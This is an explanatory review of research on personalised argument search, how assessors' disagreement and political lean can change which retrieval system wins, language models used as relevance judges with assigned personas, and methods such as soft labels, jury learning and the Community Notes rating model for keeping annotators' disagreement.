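Two teams investigated which features of a text might reveal its author's profile. The team from GESIS, a German social science institute, grouped arguments by meaning and found that the groups did not correspond to the authors' traits. Style was more informative, and according to Günzler's summary, authors with different backgrounds differed in sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary and use of pronouns. The team trained a classifier on such features to select arguments. It also tried having a language model write a typical argument for a group and then searching for similar ones, which worked less well.

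Falk and colleagues conclude from the teams' analyses that the differences between groups are more stylistic than semantic. That may be true on average but not help much with individual arguments. If older politicians write slightly longer sentences on average, a single two-sentence argument is still weak evidence of its author's age. GESIS scored 20.2 on the 2019 test with implied traits, the same as the baseline, and 13.9 on the 2023 test, where the baseline scored 13.6. It did clearly better than the baseline only on the readers' test.

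The Twente team, Leixin Zhang and Daniel Braun, predicted authors' traits from the meaning and style of their arguments. Style included argument length, common function words and part-of-speech sequences. Residence was among the easier traits to predict, but mostly because the data were unbalanced. If 70% of authors lived in the countryside, always guessing "countryside" would be right 70% of the time. Political stance was much harder to predict. Selecting arguments by predicted gender made the results worse, while selecting them by the issues an author was predicted to find important improved the results.

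Smartvote's "important issues" are policy positions, so an argument for stricter environmental rules is a fairly direct clue to its author's score for environmental protection, but a much weaker clue to age or denomination. The result for important issues therefore need not contradict the GESIS finding, even though Twente's classifier used the meaning of the arguments.

### A language model as a judge of authors

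Günzler's team, sövereign, came second in the competition, and the 2025 thesis uses the same data to examine the team's method more closely. The thesis treats relevance to the question and fit with the trait as separate judgements. The system first selects 50 arguments for each question, using SBERT similarity and an estimate of the question's topic. To estimate the topic, it adds up the similarity scores of the arguments on each topic and divides by the total for all 50. If arguments about immigration account for 80% of the total, they get a topic score of 0.8.

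A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, then scores each of the 50 arguments twice, once for how well it answers the question and once for how well it fits the trait. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns from the training questions how much weight to give each score. Because the two scores are separate, they could show which judgement a system gets wrong.

Günzler points out that choosing only 50 candidates limits what the language model can achieve. Only about 15% of authors have the requested trait, so about eight of the 50 arguments will match. Even a model that identified every author's trait correctly could fill only eight of the top 20 positions with matching arguments, for a precision of 0.40. The limit is less severe under nDCG, because those eight would be ranked first. Such a model's nDCG would average about 80 out of 100 over the competition's four list lengths.

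Sövereign's entry, which also used a language model to judge whether arguments fitted the trait, scored 21.3 on the 2019 test. The shortage of candidates therefore cannot have been the main obstacle. Either the model could not infer the writers' traits from the arguments, or the arguments did not contain enough information for anyone to do so. Having people guess the traits from the same texts would help to separate these explanations.

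Newer models may pick up clues that Mixtral missed, including the reasons an author gives for a position. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a review of how researchers detect perspectives in text, describes using argument structure for this purpose as an open research direction.

### What personalised argument search could do

Falk and colleagues wanted systems to offer people arguments that fit their own perspective, and to reduce polarisation by letting people compare arguments from different perspectives. The same search engine could do either. A young voter in Zurich could ask for arguments by people like herself, or ask what older rural politicians think about farm subsidies. The second request would broaden her view and requires no assumption about what she finds relevant.

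The case for showing people arguments by others like them rests on the Swiss readers' preference for like-minded politicians. A search engine that followed this preference would probably return more arguments that its users would choose. But if readers chose arguments because they agreed with them, the engine would mainly return arguments that its users already agreed with. The study does not support personalising by every trait in the profile. Readers did not favour politicians of their own denomination, so giving Catholics arguments by Catholics would rest on a stereotype about what Catholics want to read.

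Searchers may see a narrow range of authors even without personalisation. The organisers compared the top 20 results with random arguments on the same questions. Most systems returned slightly fewer arguments by men than the random lists contained, at most one fewer in 20, so men still dominated. All the systems favoured younger authors, particularly in the 2023 test. An engine that also filtered by age would add to an imbalance that its users could not see.

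The organisers also warn that people could use the data to build manipulative systems, so applicants have to explain what they plan to do with it. A campaign could show each group of voters the arguments most likely to appeal to it and hide the policy's drawbacks from all of them. Another risk is that a system that solved the third task could infer people's religion or politics from a few sentences they had posted. The 2024 systems were far from being able to do this from single arguments, but a person's collected posts contain much more evidence.

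Falk and colleagues propose combining personalisation with diversity. A system could favour arguments that match the user's political attitude while varying the authors' gender, age and education. This would include people whom a simple filter might leave out, but it would not reduce political narrowing, which is the main worry. A left-wing user would see left-wing arguments from a wider range of people and might never see a good argument from the right.

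The competition's diversity measure could easily miss this. It ignores any trait named in the query, so when a query specifies left-wing politics, a list written entirely by left-wing politicians isn't penalised for that uniformity. The list may score lower if all its arguments take the same side, because the organisers also wanted a balance of stances, but the score averages stance diversity with diversity in other traits. A system meant to reduce polarisation would need the opposite priority. It could match users on traits only weakly related to their opinions, such as language or region, and penalise lists that lack diversity in stance and political attitude.

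## Whether a change of assessors changes which search system wins

Researchers who test search engines have known for decades that assessors disagree about relevance. They usually treat this as a minor problem because they use the labels to compare systems, and the same systems tend to win whoever does the labelling. Experiments support this view when the assessors have similar training and their disagreements follow no consistent pattern. The view is less reliable when one group of assessors differs consistently from another, as it would if politics affected the labels.

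### The classic experiment

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested the reply on data from TREC, a series of search competitions organised by the US standards agency NIST. Thirty-three systems searched the full collection in the fourth competition, TREC-4. The assessor who wrote each topic judged the documents first, and two other assessors then rejudged a large sample of them. According to NIST's slides on the experiment, 14 assessors shared the work. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because an assessor had found nothing relevant to it.

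The assessors often disagreed. Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents that both assessors accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. If two assessors accept ten documents each and have six in common, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. A topic's author had an average overlap of 0.42 with one of the other two assessors and 0.49 with the other. These figures are too high, because the sample included 91% of the documents that the author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) estimates the overlap for all the documents at 0.30 and 0.35.

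With three opinions on each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to choose one assessor per topic, and each produces a complete set of labels. Voorhees ranked the 33 systems under different sets and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.938, which means that changing the assessors typically reversed only about 16 of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 systems. NIST's slides report similar results for other queries, measures and types of assessor.

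The winning system can change even when tau is high. If two rankings of 33 systems differ only in the order of the top two, tau is still 1 − 2/528, or 0.996. The design may also have made the rankings look somewhat more stable than they are. Documents that nobody re-judged stayed in every evaluation, presumably with their original labels, so the sets of labels differed less than they would have if the assessors had re-judged every document.

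Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016), in *Assessors Agreement*, trace two common explanations for the stability of system rankings to early work by Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton. The first is that assessors mostly disagree about borderline documents. The second is that researchers average each system's score over many queries, so a disagreement that helps a system on one query may hurt it on another.

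### A repeat with modern systems

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on TREC's 2019 Deep Learning test. Its 43 queries have no narratives defining what counts as relevant, and assessors grade short passages on a four-level scale. Eight academics who study search re-judged a sample of the passages, with two of them assigned to each query.

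Agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.17 to 0.28 between the original assessor and the two new ones, depending on the pair. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the searcher wanted. For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in "main Paris", one assessor accepted passages that only placed the airport near Paris, while another rejected most passages that gave no travel details. Background can matter even when politics doesn't, since assessors from outside the United States also found queries about American subjects harder.

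The ranking of systems nevertheless stayed much the same, with an average tau of 0.88 between the original labels and sets made entirely from the new ones. Systems based on large language models changed position most. For example, rankers that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of BM25, the older word-matching method, fell significantly.

Parry and colleagues worry that developers have gradually fitted their systems to the original assessors' opinions. When they scored the new assessors as if they were search systems, the best result was an nDCG of 0.81. Leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80 on the original labels. A system that scored well above 0.81 might therefore have learned one assessor's interpretation of the queries instead of getting better at search. In a test of argument retrieval, that interpretation could include the assessor's politics.

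### Assessors who are not interchangeable

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judges. "Gold standard" judges were experts in the search task who had written the topics, "silver standard" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze standard" judges were neither experts nor authors. The three groups disagreed a lot about individual documents. Palotti and colleagues report that replacing gold judges with silver ones hardly affected the ranking of systems, with a tau of 0.94 or 0.96 depending on the measure. Replacing them with bronze judges lowered tau to 0.66 or 0.73.

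A tau of 0.66 means that 17% of pairs of systems swapped order, compared with 2% at 0.96. Bailey and colleagues call the differences consistent but small, yet still conclude that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts. How the judges disagreed must have mattered as well as how often, since gold and silver judges also had low agreement.

Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, introduced systematic errors into labels from another TREC competition. The errors had little effect on average scores but could have a large effect on the ranking of systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* adds that simulated "conservative" assessors left the ranking stable and "liberal" ones disrupted it. The terms refer to how readily an assessor accepts a document, not to politics.

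A probable reason is that most documents are irrelevant. The assessors who wrote the TREC-4 topics accepted about 82 of every 1,000 documents as relevant. A strict assessor who wrongly rejects a tenth of these loses eight relevant documents. A lenient assessor who wrongly accepts a tenth of the other 918 adds 92 irrelevant ones. More than half of the documents labelled relevant are then mistakes, and systems get credit for returning them.

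A political group could therefore change how systems rank without favouring its own side, just by accepting more arguments as relevant than another group does. Under three of the four definitions of an argument tested in the experiment, conservative men accepted more sentences as arguments than the other groups did. If they were as lenient when judging relevance, systems that return many marginal arguments would score better with them as assessors.

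Palotti and colleagues found that changing assessors had a large effect on rankings in a test of medical search. Paid medical students provided the official labels. Unpaid medical students and volunteers without medical training then re-judged documents for 44 queries, and the researchers used each set of labels to rank 42 lists of search results. Depending on the measure, tau with the official ranking was between 0.64 and 0.81 for the unpaid students and between 0.67 and 0.75 for the laypeople. The agreement is weaker than these figures suggest, because random labels produced a tau of 0.60 on the measure where the unpaid students reached 0.64.

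The unpaid students mostly judged whether a page matched the words of the query. The official task also required assessors to consider whether the page supported the correct diagnosis. For the query "dry red and scaly feet in children", a page about dry skin would match the words but not the diagnosis, which was ringworm. The two groups in effect used different senses of "relevant". The study is a useful parallel for politics because left-wing and right-wing assessors may also disagree about what the answer to a question depends on.

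Palotti and colleagues contrast this with disagreement among the paid students, which barely affected the ranking (tau was at least 0.90). But only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid assessors. The labels for the other 53 stayed the same, so the ranking was unlikely to change much. The contrast between the groups is probably real, given the findings of Voorhees and of Bailey and colleagues, but this comparison exaggerates it.

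### When disagreement follows a political line

Averaging over topics reduces the effect of random disagreement between assessors, but not the effect of a consistent lean towards one system. Suppose that replacing the assessor on a topic changes the gap between two systems' scores by about 0.2, in a random direction. Over 50 topics, the average gap typically changes by only 0.2/√50, or about 0.03. If the new assessors instead favour one system by 0.05 on every topic, the average gap changes by 0.05 however many topics there are.

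Voorhees's experiment was unlikely to reveal a political lean. Her sets of labels combined different assessors' judgements across the topics, so if some assessors were left-wing and others right-wing, nearly every set would have mixed their labels. A test for politics would put left-leaning assessors' labels in one set and right-leaning assessors' in another, then compare the resulting system rankings.

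A small example shows how the winner could change. Left-leaning assessors mark arguments A and B as relevant, and right-leaning assessors mark C and D. System X ranks the four arguments A, B, C, D, and system Z ranks them A, C, B, D. The score is nDCG for the top two results. A relevant argument earns 1 in first place and 0.63 in second, and the total is divided by the best possible total, 1.63. With left-leaning assessors, X scores 1 and Z scores 1/1.63 = 0.61, so X wins. With right-leaning assessors, X scores 0 and Z scores 0.63/1.63 = 0.39, so Z wins.

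| | System X | System Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning assessors | 1.00 | 0.61 | X |
| Right-leaning assessors | 0.00 | 0.39 | Z |
| Average, both groups weighted equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Average, 70% left and 30% right | 0.70 | 0.55 | X |
| Score with the worse-off group | 0.00 | 0.39 | Z |

If a share w of the assessors lean left, X averages w and Z averages about 0.39 + 0.23w. X therefore wins when most assessors lean left, and Z wins when most lean right, even though neither system has changed and no assessor has made a careless mistake.

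A majority vote makes the difference larger. If 51% of the assessors lean left, the gold labels mark only A and B as relevant, and X wins by 1.00 to 0.61. These scores don't show that X returned nothing relevant for the other 49%. Judging systems by the worse-off group avoids this, but can also reward a system that serves both groups only moderately well.

The example is extreme because each group rejects all of the other side's arguments. Suppose instead that assessors accept 70% of arguments for their own side and 50% of those for the other. Call this difference of 20 percentage points g. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of left-wing arguments in two systems' top results. If the systems are otherwise equally good, the difference in the share of their results that assessors accept is

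(s₁ − s₂) × g with left-leaning assessors, and −(s₁ − s₂) × g with right-leaning ones.

X's top two arguments are both left-wing, and Z has one from each side, so X leads by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 with one group and trails by 0.10 with the other. Real systems may differ much less. If left-wing arguments made up 55% of one system's results and 45% of another's, the first would lead by only 0.02 with one group and trail by 0.02 with the other. A system that was better by more than 0.02 for other reasons would win with both groups.

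Assessors' politics are therefore most likely to change which system wins when the systems are close in quality or differ greatly in slant. If all the systems share the same slant, a change of assessors would raise or lower their scores together without changing their order. In the 2024 Swiss competition, for instance, every system favoured younger authors, so replacing young assessors with older ones might have changed the scores more than the ranking. The slant also has to be fairly consistent across questions, because a system that favours the left on taxes and the right on immigration could gain on one topic what it loses on the other.

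The size of the effect in practice is unknown. The Swiss reader study suggests that g is above zero when people receive a personal instruction, but its text doesn't give a value. Researchers would also need to measure how much the political slant of results differs between competing systems. They could do this without relevance labels if the collection records each argument's stance.

### Language models as assessors

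Developers increasingly use language models to assign relevance labels because human assessors are slow and expensive. One model with one prompt can then label every topic's arguments. If the model has a political lean, it may bias the labels in the same direction on many topics, and averaging over those topics will not remove the bias.

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, cite research suggesting that language-model judges may favour search systems built on language models. Such a preference could distort a ranking, even though it isn't political, because it would be consistent and would help some systems more than others.

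Their own experiment tested how far a model's labels depend on the role it receives. Six models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba judged documents for 54 mostly factual queries from TREC's 2020 Deep Learning test and 86 longer, more open questions from a 2024 test. The standard prompt, UMBRELA, asks for a relevance grade without assigning a role. In the other conditions, Mohtadi and colleagues added a line telling the model whom to act as. There were five roles:

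- someone whose interests fit the query
- an expert in its subject
- someone from an unrelated field
- an assessor who checks evidence and sources
- a professional rater of search results

They took the first three roles from two collections of invented people, which made eight conditions in all. For a query on whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, the matching roles in one collection were a single parent campaigning for education reform because tests had stressed their child; a sociology professor; and a nightclub interior designer. To keep the comparison fair, every model judged the same short summaries of the documents.

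Labels from the four more capable models mostly kept the ranking of systems close to the one from human labels, with tau between 0.86 and 0.96 in every role. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, was much less stable. On the 2020 test, its tau fell from 0.90 with the standard prompt to 0.63 with the evidence-checker prompt. That test had 59 systems, so the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 84 to about 320 out of 1,711. Across all the roles, this model's labels moved a system by 5.2 places on average, and moved one by 32. With the largest Qwen model, the average was less than one place.

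Even the capable models sometimes changed the order near the top. Mohtadi and colleagues also used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the leading systems. When GPT-4o acted as someone from an unrelated field, tau was 0.95 on the 2020 test and 0.94 on the 2024 test, but rank-biased overlap was 0.71 on the 2020 test and 0.99 on the 2024 test. The rankings therefore agreed much less about the best systems on the 2020 test, although tau was nearly the same on both.

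The roles did not usually help or harm the same systems under every model. On the 2020 test, the system moved in the same direction under all six models in only seven of 472 combinations of system and role. If each model had moved systems up or down at random, there would have been about 15 such combinations, or fewer if some systems kept their places. Most of the movement therefore looks like instability in the models rather than agreement among them on what, say, an evidence checker finds relevant.

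This gives some reassurance about small changes of wording, but not about politics. Mohtadi and colleagues deliberately chose roles defined by a task or skill, and left out demographic details when selecting people from one of the collections. The parent who campaigns against excessive testing comes closest to a political assessor, but the experiment has no matching campaigner in favour of testing. Most of the 2020 queries were also short and factual, so left-wing and right-wing assessors would have little reason to disagree about them.

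The six models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. The erratic results from the smallest Llama model may therefore not apply to the models that developers would now choose as assessors. When given a political role, a more capable model may apply the definition of relevance more consistently whatever the role, or it may imitate a partisan more faithfully.

### Personality and demographic personas

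Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, told five models to act as people who scored high or low on each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. Models told to be disagreeable matched human relevance labels best, though the gains were modest. For DeepSeek-V3, kappa rose from 0.275 to 0.308 on one test collection. Chen and colleagues suggest that a critical attitude helps a model distinguish grades of relevance. Closer agreement with human labels does not guarantee a better ranking of systems, because the ranking also depends on which documents the model still labels differently.

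The same personality can also have opposite effects on different models. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied priming, in which a model grades a document differently depending on whether the documents before it were good or bad. Instructing the model to be agreeable reduced priming in all eight set-ups for two Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. A developer simulating a varied pool of assessors therefore can't assume that an instruction with a known effect on one model will have the same effect on another.

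Demographic roles have been no more dependable. Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) present *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* as a study of relevance judgements, but the question was whether a tweet was sexist, or described or criticised sexism. Each of the 7,958 tweets had labels from three women and three men, spread evenly over three age groups. Five models answered the same question, first without a role and then as a man or woman, or as someone of a given age.

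All five models agreed more with the women's labels than with the men's, and telling them to be male did not reliably change this. GPT-4's agreement with men, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.325 without a role, 0.336 when told to act as a man and 0.360 when told to act as a woman. The female role also raised its agreement with women, from 0.365 to 0.401, so it seems to have brought GPT-4's answers closer to human answers in general rather than to women's in particular. For GPT-4o, every age role lowered agreement with every age group.

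None of these four studies gave a model a political identity and asked it to judge relevance. Mohtadi and colleagues cite work that used political personas to detect hate speech and moderate content, but people's reasons for disagreeing about whether a post is hateful can have little to do with whether an argument is relevant to a question.

A test on relevance could easily mislead. Suppose a model told to be conservative marks arguments about tradition as relevant but not those about economic freedom, and this changes which search system wins. This would show that the model's labels depend on the role, but the labels might reflect a stereotype that few conservatives fit. Researchers would have to compare the model's labels with those of real assessors from each political group before using them to predict which system those groups would prefer.

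## Keeping annotators' disagreement in the model: methods, arguments and objections

Suppose that five left-wing and five right-wing annotators judge two arguments about the minimum wage.

| | Left: relevant | Right: relevant | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Relevant | 0.6 |
| Argument B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Relevant | 0.6 |

Six out of ten annotators call argument A relevant, and six out of ten call argument B relevant, so a majority vote gives both the same label. So does a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. A search engine trained on either kind of label would treat A and B alike, although most right-wing users would probably find A irrelevant. To distinguish them, a model needs information about who gave which answer.

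Researchers developed the methods below for other judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic, so the results give only a rough idea of how well the methods would work for judging relevance.

### Training on soft labels

A classifier produces a probability p that an argument is relevant. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy:

loss = −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

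Here q is the target. With a majority label, q is 1 for both arguments, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. The loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.51 for a prediction of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards confident predictions. With the soft label, q is 0.6 and the loss is lowest when p is also 0.6. The loss is now 0.98 for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.67 for a prediction of 0.6.

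The model therefore learns that people disagree about A and B, but not who disagrees with whom. Sirotkina rejected soft labels because they make a split between Democrats and Republicans look the same as one between young and old. The simplest remedy is a separate soft label for each group. A would then have a label of 1.0 for the left and 0.2 for the right, and B would have 0.6 for both.

### A separate output for each annotator

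Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept every annotator's labels apart. Their model uses BERT to convert text i into a list of 768 numbers, hᵢ, which serves all annotators. Each annotator j then has a small output layer with its own weights wⱼ and bⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = σ(wⱼ · hᵢ + bⱼ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so pᵢⱼ is the predicted chance that annotator j would say yes to text i. The loss for a text is the sum of the cross-entropies for only the annotators who labelled it, so each annotator doesn't have to label every text. For a new text, the model predicts each annotator's label and takes a majority vote. Developers who knew the annotators' politics could instead average the outputs for left-wing and right-wing annotators separately, which would distinguish A from B.

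This method also avoids a problem with majority votes. If different people label different texts, two nearly identical arguments can get opposite labels because one happened to have more left-wing annotators. The majority labels then look random, even if each annotator was consistent.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. The model predicted the majority vote slightly better than one trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3, and took 9% longer to train. Separate models for each annotator took seven times as long to train and scored 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

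The same shortage affected a second test, on emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, the model with separate outputs did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. After the researchers removed 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 training labels each, it did better on four of six. The differences were small both times.

The clearer benefit was in predicting disagreement. When the model's outputs for different annotators diverged, the real annotators tended to disagree too, and this divergence generally predicted disagreement more accurately than standard measures of a model's confidence. On the Gab posts, the predicted labels also varied more than three times as much when the majority prediction was wrong as when it was right. Developers could use this variation to identify doubtful cases and send them to people.

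Most existing argument datasets have too few labels per annotator for this method. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each, whereas the 22 Swiss readers judged at most 540 arguments each and the people in the four-instruction experiment labelled about ten sentences each.

### A jury of modelled annotators

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, needed fewer labels per person because their model also learns from similar people's ratings, as a film recommender does. They used 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Each comment had five ratings, and each annotator had rated at least 20 comments. The model learns one list of numbers for the text, one for the annotator and one for each group the annotator belongs to, and combines them to predict the annotator's rating.

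The developer then decides who sits on a jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The system draws 12 annotators who fit these seats, predicts each one's rating and averages the results. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median:

verdict = median over all juries of (sum of the 12 predicted ratings / 12)

Suppose the model has learned that left-wing annotators rate the relevance of argument A at 1.0 on average and right-wing annotators rate it at 0.2. If n of the 12 jurors are left-wing and the rest are right-wing, the verdict is about (n + 0.2 × (12 − n)) / 12. An evenly split jury gives 0.6, so A counts as relevant. A jury with four left-wing members gives 0.47, so it doesn't. If both groups rate argument B at 0.6 on average, its verdict is 0.6 whatever the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues' system can search for the smallest change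 in seats that would reverse a decision, which for A is two seats if the jury starts evenly split.

On comments outside its training data, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that made one prediction for everyone and 0.81 for a version given only the annotators' groups. Group traits alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. Most of it came from each person's earlier ratings, which a developer wouldn't have for a new user.

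Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to choose juries. The 16 whose choices they could analyse gave non-white jurors 2.9 times as many seats as they had in the original data, and their juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but the method also gives considerable power to whoever assigns the seats.

### The rating model behind Community Notes

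Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, in which users write notes on misleading posts and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original scoring model, named after the pilot version. It predicts how user u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The term μ is raters' general tendency to say "helpful", and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, estimated from the ratings alone. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive and the predicted rating rises. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the 2022 version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to count as helpful.

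The model chooses these values by minimising

Σ (actual − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty on the i terms is five times as heavy as the penalty on the f terms, so the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint. In a simplified example that ignores μ and iᵤ, left-wing raters are at +1 and right-wing raters are at −1. If only left-wing people rate a note and all of them find it helpful, iₙ and fₙ must add up to about 1. The penalty is smallest when iₙ is about one sixth and fₙ about five sixths, so iₙ falls well short of 0.40. If both sides rate the note and everyone finds it helpful, fₙ is 0 and iₙ is close to 0.9.

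The same model could score arguments for relevance, but its general score, iₙ, would not separate A from B. If we ignore the penalties, both have an iₙ of 0.6. A's fₙ is 0.4, which gives 1.0 on the left (0.6 + 0.4) and 0.2 on the right (0.6 − 0.4), while B's fₙ is 0. A search engine would therefore have to use fₙ as well to detect that A appeals mainly to the left.

The general score helps more when the groups of raters differ in size. If ten left-wing and five right-wing people judged A, and accepted it at the same rates as before, the share who called it relevant would rise to 11 out of 15, or 73%, but its iₙ would stay at 0.6.

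Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes on Twitter users who had not taken part in the pilot. In December 2021, Democrats found the notes chosen by this model about three percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more. People who saw the model's notes were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. However, the researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was 26%. Although the model allows for raters' viewpoints, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

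The system also ignored raters whose verdicts matched its provisional labels less than 66% of the time. Together with a rule about the notes people had written, this removed about half of the raters. The agreement filter is less likely to exclude a political minority than one based on a plain majority, because the provisional labels already account for viewpoint. X has kept changing the system. A public comment on the website of the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, mentions a November 2025 pilot of a new way to combine scores.

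### Predicting political divisions over images

Sirotkina trained a classifier to predict which new items will divide particular groups, using about 82,000 ratings that 5,575 US adults gave to 1,264 political images. The images were about immigration, guns, abortion, LGBT rights and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Participants rated their attitude to each image on a seven-point scale, and the typical image had about 65 ratings.

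For each of 112 pairs of groups, Sirotkina calculated the gap between the two groups' average ratings of every image. She then trained a classifier to predict from the image alone whether the two groups would rate it similarly or one would rate it substantially higher. Each prediction combined the output of ten copies of the classifier, and she repeated the whole procedure ten times with different random choices.

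Her accuracy figures are medians over these ten runs, and each covers only the class on which the classifier was less accurate. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Groups compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 68.7% |
| Liberals and conservatives | 78.9% |
| People who feel warmer towards Democrats or towards Republicans | 78.5% |
| Democratic women and Republican women | 82.0% |

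The classifier could therefore often predict political divisions, but its results for different pairs of groups are hard to compare. Sirotkina used a computer to set how large a gap counted as a division, separately for each pair, so divisions may have been easier to predict for some pairs.

For age, gender, education and other social traits, accuracy was only 50% to 58%. A second model, trained on individual ratings instead of group averages, helped raise accuracy to 68.9% for age, 62.0% for gender and 61.0% for education, but it found nothing for income.

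One reason for the weaker results is that the gaps were unreliable. Sirotkina split each group's raters into random halves and calculated the gap twice. The two results correlated at 0.74 for party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. She concludes that the gender gap is 80% noise, but that figure is for gaps calculated from only half the raters. The standard correction for using all the raters, 2r / (1 + r), gives 0.33 for gender and 0.85 for party, so about two thirds of the variation in the gender gap is still noise.

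The same reliability check would work for arguments. Before training a model to predict political differences in relevance, researchers should test whether two random halves of their annotators produce the same differences. They also need enough raters in each group. When about half of each group says yes, the gap in their yes rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 5), or 32 percentage points, with five people per group, and 13 points with 30. Touché's first round had five workers per text in total, which is far too few to measure such a gap.

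The accuracy figures apply less well to judgements of relevance, because participants reported their attitude to an image, which is closer to agreeing with an argument than to finding it relevant. A classifier for arguments could also score well just by recognising which side an argument takes, so researchers should test it on arguments that all take the same side as well.

### The case for modelling disagreement

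The argument for these methods has four premises:

1. Annotators disagree systematically.
2. Their disagreement is not error.
3. A single label favours the larger group.
4. Models that keep the disagreement serve users better.

Each premise is true of some tasks and doubtful for others, so the argument has to be made again for relevance labels.

#### Systematic or random?

Chance can easily produce a split that looks political, as the opening example shows. If politics made no difference, the six "relevant" votes for argument A would fall randomly among the ten annotators. All five people on either side would be among the six in 10 of the 210 possible arrangements, or one in 21. A collection with 1,000 arguments that split people six to four would therefore contain about 48 with the same pattern as A by chance. A model that kept every vote would also keep these chance patterns.

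Supporters can reply that if a model trained on some arguments can predict which groups will disagree about others, the disagreement must follow a real pattern and not be due to chance. Sirotkina's classifier passes this test for politics and images, but nobody has reported a comparable test for relevance.

Another objection is that group traits reveal little about individuals. Matthias Orlikowski and co-authors found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) that adding layers for social groups to a model of toxicity ratings did not significantly improve its predictions of individual ratings. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), language models trained with annotators' traits did predict better, but mainly because the traits helped the models identify particular annotators.

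*PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025) tested models on annotators whose labels the models had not seen, and found that adding the annotators' traits had mixed effects. The F1 score fell from 0.555 to 0.542 for irony, but rose from 0.688 to 0.691 for hate speech and from 0.340 to 0.400 for the safety of chatbot conversations. A model given a few of each annotator's own labels and no traits did better on the chatbot task, scoring 0.434.

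These results are a good reason not to guess what a user finds relevant from their age or party, but a weaker reason to ignore group differences. Suppose that 60% of left-wing and 40% of right-wing annotators would accept a typical borderline argument. Knowing an annotator's politics would then raise the chance of guessing their verdict correctly only from 50% to 60%. But a left-wing panel would accept 50% more such arguments than a right-wing one, which could easily affect a search system's score.

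#### Perspective or error?

Annotators also misread texts and click the wrong button. Even a persistent difference between groups may be a mistake if the task has a rule that one group ignores. Paul Röttger and co-authors (2022) distinguish two kinds of annotation project. A descriptive project is meant to capture what different people believe, so disagreement is welcome. A prescriptive project is meant to get everyone to apply one belief consistently, so disagreement means that the guidelines or the annotators have failed. A platform enforcing its own hate speech policy needs a prescriptive project.

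Relevance labels can be descriptive or prescriptive. The Swiss readers followed a descriptive instruction, since they chose whatever seemed relevant to them, while Touché's narratives are prescriptive. If a guideline counts arguments on either side as relevant, an annotator who rejects every opposing argument is making a mistake, and modelling that annotator faithfully would reproduce it.

Discussion can help to distinguish mistakes from differences in perspective. Romberg (2022), in *Is Your Perspective Also My Perspective?*, used data from five coders who judged how concrete citizens' transport proposals were. The project team refined the guidelines and trained the coders until those who still disagreed could each argue convincingly for their verdicts. This is a reasonable test, although articulate people can also defend a careless answer.

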